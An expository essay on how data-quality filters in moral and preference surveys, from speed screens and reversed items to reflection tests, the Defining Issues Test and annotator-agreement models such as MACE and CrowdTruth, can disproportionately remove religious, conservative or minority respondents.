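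Keeping the non-traders created a different problem. Ruzsa and colleagues had good reason to screen the data, because 39% of the valuations had taken ten seconds or less. But they applied the screens for speed and inconsistency only to traders and removed 69% of them, which raised non-traders from 16% of the initial sample to 38% of the people whose answers counted towards the final values. If traders valued a condition at 0.5 on average, the overall average would be 0.58 with non-traders at 16% and 0.69 with them at 38%. Designers who exempt a group from a filter should check that they have not given it extra influence.

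Jakubczyk and colleagues defend correcting for religion. They suspect that the method produces the difference between religious and other respondents, and that the two groups do not really disagree about how bad illness is, though they say this needs further testing. Removing the effect of religiosity lowered the Polish values by 0.046 on average, which would make curing an illness appear to do more good and could affect funding decisions for patients of every faith. This argument is reasonable when the aim is to measure the burden of illness, but it does not apply to a survey about the ethics of shortening life, where the religious difference is part of what the survey should measure.

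A follow-up question can show why some people refuse. Spencer and colleagues started with 20-year lives and offered people who kept refusing the chance to give up one year, then six months, then three. Someone who accepts the smallest loss was weighing time against health but did not think avoiding the illness was worth a whole year, while someone who still refuses may be following a rule.

### Protest answers and protected values

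Environmental economists encounter similar refusals when they ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland or a species. Some people answer zero because they cannot afford to pay or do not care about the wetland or species. Others answer zero because they think the polluter should pay or that nature should not have a price. Economists call this second kind of zero a protest answer and commonly delete it.

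Suppose 60 of 100 people would pay an average of €30, 15 place no value on the wetland and 25 protest. The average is €18 if the protests count as zeros and €24 if the economists delete them. Neither figure represents the protesters' view. Counting them as zeros treats them as indifferent to the wetland, when some may care about it more than anyone else in the survey. Clive Spash and Nick Hanley found in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (1995) that a significant proportion of people refused to trade biodiversity for other goods.

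Health economists delete protest answers too. *Monetary Valuation of a Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY) for Depressive Disorders* excluded people who would pay nothing for better health because "the government should pay". The stated reason was that they had not understood that the scenario was hypothetical. Some may not have, but a person can understand the scenario and still hold the common political view that health care should be free to the patient. Excluding that view as a misunderstanding leaves a sample of people who accept the idea of paying.

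The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such refusals in *Protected Values* (1997). A protected value is one a person will not trade for anything else, especially money. They argued that these values come from rules against certain actions, so the size of the consequences matters little. Someone with a rule against destroying natural forests may think it just as wrong to destroy a small one as a large one. A test designer who expects answers to vary with the number of trees will read identical answers as inattention.

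Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) that people can disapprove of even considering some trades. Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. Respondents with this attitude may well refuse such a trade immediately, and a filter that removes fast responses would then exclude them for following their principles.

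People sometimes overstate how absolute their values are. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own rules, and many conceded that a large enough benefit could justify breaking them. A refusal on a survey may therefore mean "never" or only "not for anything you are likely to offer me". Either way, the respondent has understood the question and rejected the trade offered.

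### Deleting "irrational" choices

The kidney surveys resemble what economists call discrete choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in a few features. Researchers have deleted responses from such experiments mainly because respondents chose an option that was worse in every respect or always decided by a single feature, regardless of the others.

Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere criticised the practice in *Deleting 'Irrational' Responses from Discrete Choice Experiments: A Case of Investigating or Imposing Preferences?* (2006). They accepted that some choices are irrational, but argued that researchers often cannot tell which. A respondent may infer something from the description that the researchers did not intend, such as that a cheaper treatment must be worse. Deleting such choices can remove valid preferences and bias the sample, and it leaves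 less data to analyse. It may also be unnecessary, because the usual statistical models already allow for some error in people's choices.

In *Rationalising the 'Irrational'* (2009), Mandy Ryan, Verity Watson and Vikki Entwistle asked respondents to think aloud. They found that some respondents' reasoning made sense even though standard tests had labelled them irrational.

Always deciding by one feature is an especially weak reason to exclude a respondent. To find out how a perfectly consistent person would score, Boerstler and colleagues simulated one who gives the kidney to whichever patient has waited longer. If the patients have waited equally long, this person compares their number of elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Because waiting time decides every case in which it differs, a filter against people who decide by a single feature could remove this respondent, although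 many people would consider "first come, first served" the fairest rule.

The simulation also showed a flaw in using statistical models to judge consistency. In the larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the simulated respondent agreed on only about 89% of new pairs, compared with 80 to 83% for real participants. The method could therefore account for more than half of the real participants' apparent inconsistency.

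Dominance tests, in which one option is better in every way that matters, are easier to justify. Attema and colleagues describe a time trade-off that opens with a choice between ten years of illness and ten years of full health. Choosing the illness suggests the respondent has not understood the task. The woman who refuses to trade would pass, because she can choose health here without giving up any years of life. The test can therefore identify people who misunderstood the question without excluding those who refuse to trade on principle.

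A dominance test is only as neutral as its designer's view of what makes an option better. Boerstler and colleagues checked attention with a patient who would lose years of life from a transplant, and hardly any moral view favours giving that patient the kidney. A test that failed people for choosing a patient who drinks more and has a criminal record over an otherwise identical patient would be less neutral, because anyone who thinks a patient's past should not affect their treatment has no reason to prefer either patient.

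Designers also test whether people rank illnesses in a sensible order. Valuing a severe illness above a milder form of it is hard to defend as a moral position, but it is very common. Attema and colleagues warn that excluding everyone who does so could remove up to half of the respondents, and that some of these reversals may just reflect uncertainty. Studies in Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people only if the reversal was greater than 0.5 on the scale from death to perfect health. In Hungary, Ruzsa and colleagues first allowed reversals of up to 0.10. They then added a rule against uninformative answers, which happened to remove everyone who still had a reversal of any size.

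### Tolerance of contradiction across cultures

Even a test that relies only on logic can favour some cultures over others. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* (Zhang, Noels and colleagues, 2017) reviews research showing that East Asians are more likely than North Americans to describe themselves as both outgoing and shy, and that their descriptions vary more with who they are with. Psychologists link this to a belief, common in East Asian philosophy, that everything changes and contains its own opposite. A general emphasis on the group does not seem to explain the difference, because people in Mexico, also a collectivist country, are no less consistent than Australians.

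Zhang and colleagues also studied Canadians who had grown up with two cultures. Those with Latin American backgrounds described themselves more consistently across roles than those with East Asian backgrounds. Within these groups, people who felt that their two cultures were compatible tended to be more consistent than people who felt torn between them. A consistency score could therefore partly measure how compatible a person finds their two cultures. This research covers how people describe their personalities, and it is less certain that the same differences appear in moral judgments.

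Many questionnaires test consistency with reversed items, which are pairs of statements meant to express opposite views. For example, a survey might ask people to rate "Grown children should obey their parents" and "Grown children should make their own decisions" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The designer reverses the second rating by subtracting it from 6 and compares it with the first:

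inconsistency = | first rating − (6 − second rating) |

Someone who answers 5 and 1 gets a perfect score of 0. Someone who answers 4 to both gets 2, and someone who answers 5 to both gets 4, the worst possible score. But a person can sincerely agree with both statements, believing that adults owe their parents obedience in some matters and should decide others for themselves. A careless respondent who ticks 3 every time also gets a perfect score.

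In *Do Reverse-Worded Items Confound Measures in Cross-Cultural Consumer Research?* (2003), Nancy Wong, Aric Rindfleisch and James Burroughs found a similar problem with a questionnaire on materialism. Its reversed items worked less well as opposites in East and Southeast Asian countries than in the United States. Rewriting the statements as questions reduced the problem. Using the original items as a filter would therefore have removed some respondents because of a fault in the wording.

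Education can have a similar effect. Beatrice Rammstedt, Lewis Goldberg and Ingwer Borg (2010) analysed personality questionnaires from two representative samples of German adults. The answers of highly educated people fitted the expected pattern, but those of less educated people fitted it only loosely. Less educated people varied widely in how readily they agreed with statements of any kind. Once the researchers corrected for each person's tendency to agree, the pattern appeared at every level of education. The less educated respondents had therefore given meaningful answers, which a filter on reversed items could have thrown away.

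## Tests of reflection, open-mindedness and moral maturity

Respondents can read every question and give the same answers a week later without having thought much about them, so a designer who wants considered judgments may add a test of how respondents think. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses trick questions, scales of actively open-minded thinking measure views on how people should treat evidence, and the Defining Issues Test measures which considerations respondents find most important in a moral dilemma. Religious or conservative respondents have scored lower on each of these tests in many samples, though the size of the gap depends on the test's wording and who takes it.

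### Trick questions

Shane Frederick introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). In the best known of its three puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. Many immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The test rewards people who check their first idea. It looks like a neutral filter because its questions have right answers and aren't about morality.

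Scores vary widely with education. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18 out of 3 in Frederick's data, and students at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57. About a third of his participants, who were mostly students, got nothing right. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, gave reworded puzzles to 539 Americans who matched the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and regions, and 70% got nothing right. A rule that required one correct answer would have excluded that 70%. A designer could not have selected the top half of scorers, because only 30% scored above zero and everyone else was tied.

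The link with religion is weaker. Gordon Pennycook, Robert Ross, Derek Koehler and Jonathan Fugelsang combined 31 studies with 15,078 participants in *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers* (2016). They found a correlation of −0.18 between test scores and religious belief, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The link also varies between countries. Will Gervais and colleagues tested 3,461 people in 13 societies for *Analytic Atheism: A Cross-Culturally Weak and Fickle Phenomenon?* (2018). They found the inverse relationship in the pooled data, but it was robust in only three individual countries. In an international survey, the same minimum score could therefore remove believers disproportionately in one country and hardly affect their share in another.

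Researchers have also studied whether people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test give more utilitarian verdicts, such as approving of killing one person to save five, and the answer seems to depend on the puzzles used. In *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) found that puzzles with no tempting wrong answer predicted utilitarian judgment as well as the usual trick questions did. Resisting a first impression may therefore not be what links test scores to utilitarian judgment. In *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (2019), Nick Byrd and Paul Conway reported that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles tended to be more utilitarian, while those who did well on logic puzzles tended both to be more utilitarian and to give more weight to rules against causing harm. A designer who chooses arithmetic puzzles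 over logic puzzles may therefore favour utilitarianism without knowing it.

A reflection filter could also change the results for Haidt's brother and sister story. In *Are Good Reasoners More Incest-Friendly?* (2014), Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin asked Americans about harmful acts such as theft and about harmless breaches of convention, including consensual sex between adult siblings. People with high reflection scores tended to treat only the harmful acts as wrong regardless of what society thinks, while people with low scores more often treated the harmless ones that way too. Differences in education, age and political orientation did not fully explain this difference, so weighting by those traits would not fully restore the views of people who condemn harmless acts.

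### What "belief" means to a religious respondent

In the 1980s Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking, which involves looking for evidence against one's own view and being willing to change one's mind. In 1997 Keith Stanovich and Richard West published a questionnaire to measure it, with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". In the latest version, people rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). The scorer reverses the ratings for statements that express closed-mindedness, so strong disagreement with them earns six points. People with high totals do better on many tests of reasoning and are less likely to believe in superstitions or conspiracy theories, so a designer has some reason to want them in a sample.

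In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine statements about revising beliefs, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". Such statements made up 10 of the 41 items in the group's long questionnaire, but a much higher proportion of the shorter versions that other researchers used. In a 2013 study of religion and moral thinking, Jared Piazza and Justin Landy used seven items, five of them about revising beliefs. Scores correlated at −0.58 to −0.70 with measures of religiosity. The strongest correlation was with the view that morality rests on God's authority, so a filter based on this short scale would have come close to screening people by their moral theory. Baron and colleagues used eight items, four of them about revising beliefs, and found a correlation of −0.61 with religiosity.

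Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, say these results surprised them because their own studies had consistently found correlations of only −0.25 to −0.40. They traced the difference to the word "belief". The statements don't name a belief, so respondents have to supply one. A secular person may think of something minor, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, and readily agree that evidence should settle it. A religious person may think of their faith in God. Both can answer honestly, but the religious person has answered a much harder question. Stanovich and Toplak suggest imagining how a secular opponent of Donald Trump would respond to a statement about revising the belief that voting against him in 2020 was right.

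They had tested this explanation in *The Need for Intellectual Diversity in Psychological Science* (2019). In their older data, the items about revising beliefs were more closely related to religiosity than the other items were, but they did not predict superstition or belief in conspiracy theories any better. In a new experiment, the word "belief" lowered the scores of highly religious people in particular.

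Pennycook and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they randomly gave people either the original wording, which asked about "beliefs", or a version that asked about "opinions". The correlation between scores and religious belief was −0.42 with "beliefs" and −0.20 with "opinions". With about 220 people answering the religion questions in each condition, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The new wording also raised scores overall. With "beliefs", 43% of people scored at or below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 20% with "opinions". A designer who used the midpoint as the cut-off would have excluded less than half as many people by changing that one word.

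Stanovich and Toplak blame themselves for missing the problem for two decades. They write that "those of us constructing the items were all secularists", and that they would have noticed sooner if the correlations had run the other way. They think a more intellectually diverse laboratory might have stopped using the items years earlier. Stanovich told The College Fix that he wanted to publish the 2019 study quickly to correct a possible error he had helped create.

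Some of the other items they had used were more obviously slanted. Their first questionnaire included a borrowed statement that people should "look to our religious authorities for decisions on moral issues", and agreeing with it lowered the respondent's score. The questionnaire had no matching item about deferring to secular experts, and Stanovich and Toplak ask why relying on a theologian should be more closed-minded than relying on a university bioethicist. Another borrowed item gave points for agreeing that other societies' ideas of right and wrong may be right for them. Someone who believes in universal human rights could lose points for a moral view that has nothing to do with open-mindedness. Such items break Rawls's rule against defining competent judges by what they say. Other researchers who analysed the 41-item version statistically found a cluster made up largely of such items,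 which they labelled "Liberalism".

### How many religious respondents would remain

A correlation can be turned into a pass rate with some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that test scores and religiosity both follow a bell curve, that their relationship is equally strong at every level, and that the designer keeps the top half of scorers. Then

share of the more religious half who pass = 1/2 − arcsin(size of the correlation)/π

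with the arcsine in radians. For a correlation of −0.42, this is 0.5 − 0.433/3.142, or about 36%. If the correlation were zero, half of every group would pass. The table gives the results for three versions of the open-mindedness scale, and adds the pass rate for the most religious tenth of the sample.

| Version of the scale | Correlation with religiosity | More religious half who pass | Most religious tenth who pass |
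|---|---|---|---|
| Short scales with many "belief" items | about −0.65 | 27% | 8% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "beliefs" | −0.42 | 36% | 21% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "opinions" | −0.20 | 44% | 36% |

The filter keeps half the sample, so the third column also shows the more religious half's share of the people who remain. That share was 50% before the filter.

Reweighting could bring the more religious half back up to 50% of the sample, but with the "beliefs" wording, the most devout would still make up only about 12% of that half, down from a fifth. Finer categories of religiosity would help. With the short scales, though, only about 8 of the 100 most religious people in a sample of 1,000 would remain, and each would have to represent more than 12 people.

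### How much of the gap is real

Changing the wording reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Pennycook and colleagues found that the "opinions" version still predicted less religious belief, weaker attachment to traditional moral values and fewer conservative opinions. They conclude that people's views about evidence help shape what they believe about everything else. A correlation cannot establish this, since a religious upbringing could equally shape people's views about evidence.

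The original wording can also be defended. Pennycook and colleagues cite Baron's view that willingness to change one's beliefs is the most central part of open-minded thinking. If so, someone who exempts their belief in God from evidence deserves the lower score, and a version that lets them answer with other beliefs in mind will score them too high. Pennycook and colleagues add that "opinion" may suggest a matter of taste, which anyone can give up easily, so the new wording could have made the test easier for everyone as well as fairer to believers. But the argument for the original wording only works if secular respondents also answer with their deepest convictions in mind, and nothing in the wording prompts them to.

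Stanovich and Toplak accept that a correlation of about −0.20 to −0.30 is real. They attribute it to some people being more comfortable with ideas that feel natural or that they have absorbed through repetition in familiar surroundings. Their revised 13-item scale replaces "belief" with "opinion" or "something I think". In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, they describe using it in a survey of about 680 people. Scores had a correlation of −0.33 with religiosity, slightly outside their range, and 0.36 with liberal ideology. By the method used for the table, 39% of the more religious half would pass.

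The same survey is good evidence that the scale measures more than liberalism. Liberals scored slightly higher than conservatives on a measure of left-wing authoritarianism, but open-minded people scored lower on it, as they did on the right-wing version. Stanovich and Toplak also chose nine disputed claims that would appeal to liberals, such as that Trump's campaign had staged the 2024 attempt to assassinate him. Liberals were more likely to accept each one. Open-minded people were not significantly more likely to accept any of them and were significantly less likely to accept five. A filter based on the scale would therefore remove some left-wing views too. But most of the nine claims were about facts or hidden plots, so the result does not show that the scale is neutral between sincere moral views.

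It is also unclear whether people with high scores treat opposing moral views fairly. The scale's creators set out to measure something close to this fairness. Its absence is called myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already thinks. In an earlier experiment, Toplak and Stanovich asked people for arguments on several public issues. People gave more arguments for their own side, and those with high open-mindedness scores were just as one-sided as the rest. Several later studies by different teams found the same. Conservatives score lower on the scale than liberals but show no more myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call the finding "very troubling" and conclude that researchers need to observe how people handle evidence against a view they hold, rather than only ask whether such evidence matters.

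The scale can also select for certain moral views within a political party. In their third study, Pennycook and colleagues gave the "opinions" version to 778 Americans. Among Democrats, those with higher scores were more supportive of same-sex marriage, with a correlation of 0.31. If a designer kept only the higher-scoring half of Democrats, the formula above implies that about 40% of the less supportive half would pass, compared with about 60% of the more supportive half. The ratio of those pass rates is 0.67, close to the 0.64 in the invented survey. Among Republicans the correlation was only 0.12, so the same filter would change their results much less.

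Democrats with high scores were more likely to oppose capital punishment, while Republicans with high scores were more likely to support it. A filter that removed low scorers would make the parties look further apart than they are, even if it removed the same number of people from each, and weighting by party cannot correct this.

### Kohlberg's stages of moral development

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages, grouped into three levels. At the preconventional level, people judge acts by the rewards and punishments that follow. At the conventional level, they appeal to the norms of their group and later to law and order. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles of fairness, which they can also use to criticise the law. Kohlberg held that people move through the stages in a fixed order and never go back. His followers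 added that people cannot properly understand reasoning from stages above their own.

James Rest turned this theory into a written test, the Defining Issues Test, in the 1970s. In its best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. Respondents see twelve considerations and rank the four most important. One is whether the community's laws will be upheld, which belongs to the conventional level. Another concerns the values that should govern how people treat each other, which belongs to the postconventional level. The first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The main result is

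P score = 100 × (points given to postconventional considerations ÷ all points)

Someone whose first and fourth choices are postconventional would score 50 on that dilemma, whether or not they think Heinz should steal the drug.

Ignoring the respondent's verdict is a real safeguard, but the considerations can still reflect a particular moral outlook. A respondent who understands the argument from fairness and still thinks respect for law matters more will get a low score. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), who defend the test, mention in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* a review that lists 37 statistically significant associations between high scores and liberal political attitudes, mostly with correlations of 0.40 to 0.60. A 1985 review cited in *Relation between Social Conservatism* also found cultural differences, with people in Eastern and traditional cultures generally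 reaching lower levels of moral reasoning than people in developed Western ones.

### Conservatives who answered as radicals

Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone tested whether low scorers fail to understand the higher stages. For *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), they had left-wing, moderate and right-wing students take the Defining Issues Test twice. Students first answered for themselves, and left-wing students had the highest P scores. They then answered as either an extreme conservative or a radical would. Right-wing students who answered as radicals raised their P scores to the level of left-wing students given the same instructions. Students of every political view scored lower when they answered as conservatives.

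The right-wing students were good at picking out postconventional reasoning, so they seem to have understood it but preferred something else when they answered for themselves. Emler and colleagues concluded that "Moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing". If they were right, a minimum P score would remove dissent, because it would exclude people who can recognise postconventional reasoning but reject it.

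In an earlier experiment that seemed to support Kohlberg's side, McGeorge (1975) asked people to fake good or bad results on the test and found that they could lower their scores but not raise them. Emler and colleagues argued that this was because a conservative trying to give the best possible answer will still choose a conservative one. A weakness of their own experiment is that students may have recognized the radical answers from their abstract wording or from political stereotypes, without understanding the arguments. The test includes some impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who choose by style, but these would not catch someone who relies on stereotypes.

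Later experiments found otherwise. *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes three by Fisher and Sweeney, all with accounting students. Two repeated the role-playing design, with similar results. In the third, 221 students took the test under either the standard instructions or new ones asking them to identify the statements meant to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Under the standard instructions, liberals scored higher than everyone else. Under the new ones, conservatives scored higher and liberals scored lower than under the standard ones, and the political difference disappeared. A designer who filtered people by their scores under the new instructions would have excluded conservatives and liberals at similar rates. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) also reports an experiment in which the test showed political bias.

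Bernardi and colleagues found no such effect. Among their 115 students, liberals initially scored slightly lower than conservatives, and pretending to be extremely liberal or conservative made no significant difference to scores. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that Fisher and Sweeney's findings came from a seven-point scale of political views that counted only the exact midpoint as moderate. But they still found no effect when they regrouped their own students the same way, so the scale is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Their students were younger than Fisher and Sweeney's and had lower scores, and only about 22 were liberals, too few to detect a modest effect.

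### The defenders' reply

The test's defenders accepted that people can change their scores when told to. Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, argued that such role-playing experiments give no direct evidence on the test's validity, though they agreed that moral and political reasoning overlap. On this view, a conservative can imitate a radical's answers without being able to produce the reasoning behind them. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a designer who wants to exclude low scorers needs evidence that those people lack understanding.

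Narvaez and colleagues tried to show that the scores provide information beyond a person's politics. They sent questionnaires to members of a conservative Baptist church and a liberal United Church of Christ congregation in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis and St Paul. The Baptists had more education but a lower average P score, 32.4 compared with 41.7. If scores in each church followed a bell curve and a designer required at least 37, about 34% of the Baptists and 62% of the liberal congregation would pass.

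The researchers also measured opinions on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia, free speech and gay rights. People with higher P scores were more supportive of civil liberties, with a correlation of 0.65. Scores still predicted these opinions after the researchers controlled for political identity and how literally people took Christian teachings. This also held in a second sample of 62 students. Narvaez and colleagues reasonably conclude that the test measures something other than politics or religion.

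The same finding makes the test harder to use as a filter. Among people with the same politics and equally literal religious beliefs, low scorers support civil liberties less. Excluding them therefore makes each group in the sample more supportive of civil liberties than it really is, even if designers weight the sample by both politics and religion.

In the church study, Narvaez and colleagues also applied an ordinary quality filter, dropping anyone who had left a measure incomplete or failed the test's consistency checks. They kept 50 of the 87 Baptists who had replied and 46 of the 80 members of the liberal church, about 57% of each, so the balance between the churches hardly changed. But most of the people they dropped were over 60. The researchers assumed that these members had difficulty with the materials, which is weak evidence of the quality of their moral judgment.

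The political gap may be smaller in most samples than in these two churches. The review that Narvaez and colleagues mention counted only statistically significant associations, which tend to be the larger ones. When other researchers pooled 14 samples with 12,814 people, the average association between moral reasoning and political orientation was −0.07. They found no association between moral reasoning and religiosity across 15 samples. There can still be large gaps in particular places when the average is near zero, as the Baptists' scores show, so designers cannot use the average to predict whom a minimum score would remove from their own survey.

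## Scoring respondents by their agreement with others

A program can calculate an agreement score from answers people have already given, without the extra questions or theory of good thinking that a reflection test needs. The idea comes from tasks such as medical diagnosis, where someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is probably making mistakes, but someone who does so on moral questions may simply hold unpopular views.

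### Estimating the answers and the respondents together

Designers who knew the right answers could tell which respondents to trust, and designers who knew whom to trust could work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once. They were dealing with errors in patient records, where nobody knew the correct entry. Their model assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody sees. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe how a computer can fit it to yes/no items:

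1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each respondent says "yes" when the guess is "yes", and "no" when the guess is "no".
3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more influence to respondents with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 works by multiplying odds. The program starts with the odds that any item's true answer is "yes", and each respondent multiplies them by

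(chance of this respondent's answer if the truth is "yes") ÷ (chance of the same answer if the truth is "no")

A "yes" from someone who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by 19 (0.95/0.05). An answer from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose eight people with 95% accuracy say "yes" and two people with 50% accuracy say "no". Starting from even odds, the model's odds of "yes" rise to 19⁸, or about 17 billion to one, which is near certainty even though two of the ten people disagreed.

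*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes a later model, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), that gives each respondent a competence score, the probability that they are trying to answer a given item. In this model, anyone who tries gives the true answer, while anyone who isn't trying answers from a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as usually clicking the first option. The program looks for the competence scores and habits that make the recorded answers most probable, and works out the likely true answers along with them.

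To keep their model simple, Hovy and colleagues assumed that anyone who tries gives the correct answer, though they knew that real people sometimes try and fail. If the estimated truth is "yes", the model therefore treats everyone who answered "no" as not trying, including people who sincerely disagree. Dawid and Skene's model allows for people who try and make mistakes, but it still treats the "no" as an error. Both models assume that each item has one true answer, so two people who disagree cannot both be right. Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe this as a feature of the whole family of models in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among raters.

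### A careful dissenter with the score of a coin

Suppose 80% of respondents belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority, and both groups answer a set of yes/no questions with perfect care. The groups agree on half of the questions and give opposite answers on the other half. The model will take the majority's answers as true, so each member of the minority will score 50%, which is what someone who tossed a coin for each question would score on average.

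Raykar and Yu define a spammer as someone whose answers do not depend on the truth, and they score each respondent by

(share of true "yes" items answered "yes" + share of true "no" items answered "no" − 1)²

A perfect respondent scores 1, and someone who answers by coin toss scores 0. If the divisive questions are spread evenly between the two kinds of item, the minority member also scores 0, because (0.5 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0.

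MACE gives a similar result. Someone who is trying on a share *c* of the items, and clicks at random on the rest, matches the true answer on *c* + (1 − *c*)/2 of them. If the minority member's matches are explained this way, then

competence = 1 − 2 × (share of questions that divide the groups)

The careful minority member's score falls from 0.8 when a tenth of the questions are divisive to 0.5 when a quarter are, and to 0 when half are. The table covers the case where half are divisive, and compares this member with someone who answers by coin toss and with a majority member who clicks at random on 40% of the questions.

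| Respondent | Matches the majority's answer | Approximate MACE competence | Average agreement with other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful majority member | 100% | 1 | 90% |
| Majority member, 40% random clicks | 80% | 0.6 | 74% |
| Careful minority member | 50% | 0 | 60% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The careless majority member scores higher than the careful minority member on every measure. Average agreement does separate the minority member from the coin-tosser, because minority members agree with each other, but the gap shrinks as the minority gets smaller. In a minority of 5%, the careful member's average agreement would be 52.5%, compared with 50% for the coin-tosser.

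If more than half of the questions are divisive, the minority member agrees with the majority less often than a coin flip would. Raykar and Yu call such a respondent "malicious" and note that Dawid and Skene's method automatically reverses their answers. With 70% divisive questions, the minority member matches the majority 30% of the time, so their "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.43 (0.3/0.7). Minority members' votes then count as evidence for the view those members oppose. This could happen in a moral survey whose designers chose questions because people disagree about them.

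Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They created 150 artificial raters, divided 80/20 into two groups, and 500 items with two possible answers. Each item received five answers, and up to a quarter of the answers were spam. Majority voting, MACE, Dawid and Skene's model and two related methods all recovered the majority's views accurately, but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's as the share of divisive items rose. MACE's competence scores correlated with the raters' true competence at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.81 for a model that estimates a separate answer for each group. Ivey and colleagues warn that designers who use the older models can mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones.

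Real respondents are less consistent than simulated ones. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some of the disagreement in any dataset is probably noise. But the models can be too confident about real data. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied Dawid and Skene's model to two collections of chatbot conversations that people had judged safe or unsafe. The model assigned a probability of more than 99% to a single answer for 92% of the conversations in one collection and 98% in the other. It also estimated that people recognised the conversations it inferred to be safe only 50 to 61% of the time, which is close to chance, and those it inferred to be unsafe 78 to 83% of the time.

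Adding raters did little to correct this. In the second collection, Kohli measured how far each method's results were from the split of opinion among all the raters. When the number of raters per conversation rose from 10 to 20, the distance fell from 0.32 to 0.06 for simple percentages, but only from 4.29 to 3.23 for the model. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison takes the split of opinion as the standard. If each conversation really is safe or unsafe and some raters got it wrong, the test penalises the model for correcting their errors.

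### A score designed to respect disagreement

Some methods try to avoid punishing people for disagreeing about unclear questions. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, criticise the usual reliance on agreement, because people may disagree when a question is ambiguous or when they see it from different perspectives. Their method, CrowdTruth, therefore scores the questions as well as the people. A respondent's score is

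quality = (average agreement with each other respondent) × (agreement with everyone else's combined answers)

Both parts give less weight to questions that people disagree about. The program starts by giving every person and question the highest score, then recalculates all the scores repeatedly until they settle. People with low scores have less influence on everyone else's scores in the next round.

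CrowdTruth protects respondents when a question splits the sample evenly, but it protects a small minority much less. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 workers, 19 of whom choose one label while one chooses another. The lone worker's score falls sharply because everyone else agrees. In the first round, the quality of a yes/no question is the share of pairs of respondents who gave the same answer. This is 0.90 for a 19-to-1 split and 0.47 for a 10-to-10 split, so disagreeing with others counts about twice as much on the question with one dissenter.

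Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that measuring agreement between pairs of workers can help identify "communities of thought". A designer could use this measure to look for a religious minority whose members consistently agree with one another. But members of a small community still get lower quality scores when they depart from the consensus.

### What the scores removed from real surveys

To find out whom agreement scores remove, researchers need data that includes spammers' answers and identifies the spammers by some other method. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets but could use only two, because many of the others had no record of who the spammers were or no longer included their answers.

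In one of the two, DICES-350, 123 people each judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale, and 19 of them were marked as spammers in the dataset. In the other, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of the work. That survey had 40 spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the respondents in each dataset by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth quality and by average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people, corrected for chance. For comparison, they also ranked respondents at random. They then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked respondents and checked how many people each method had correctly classified as spammers or genuine respondents.

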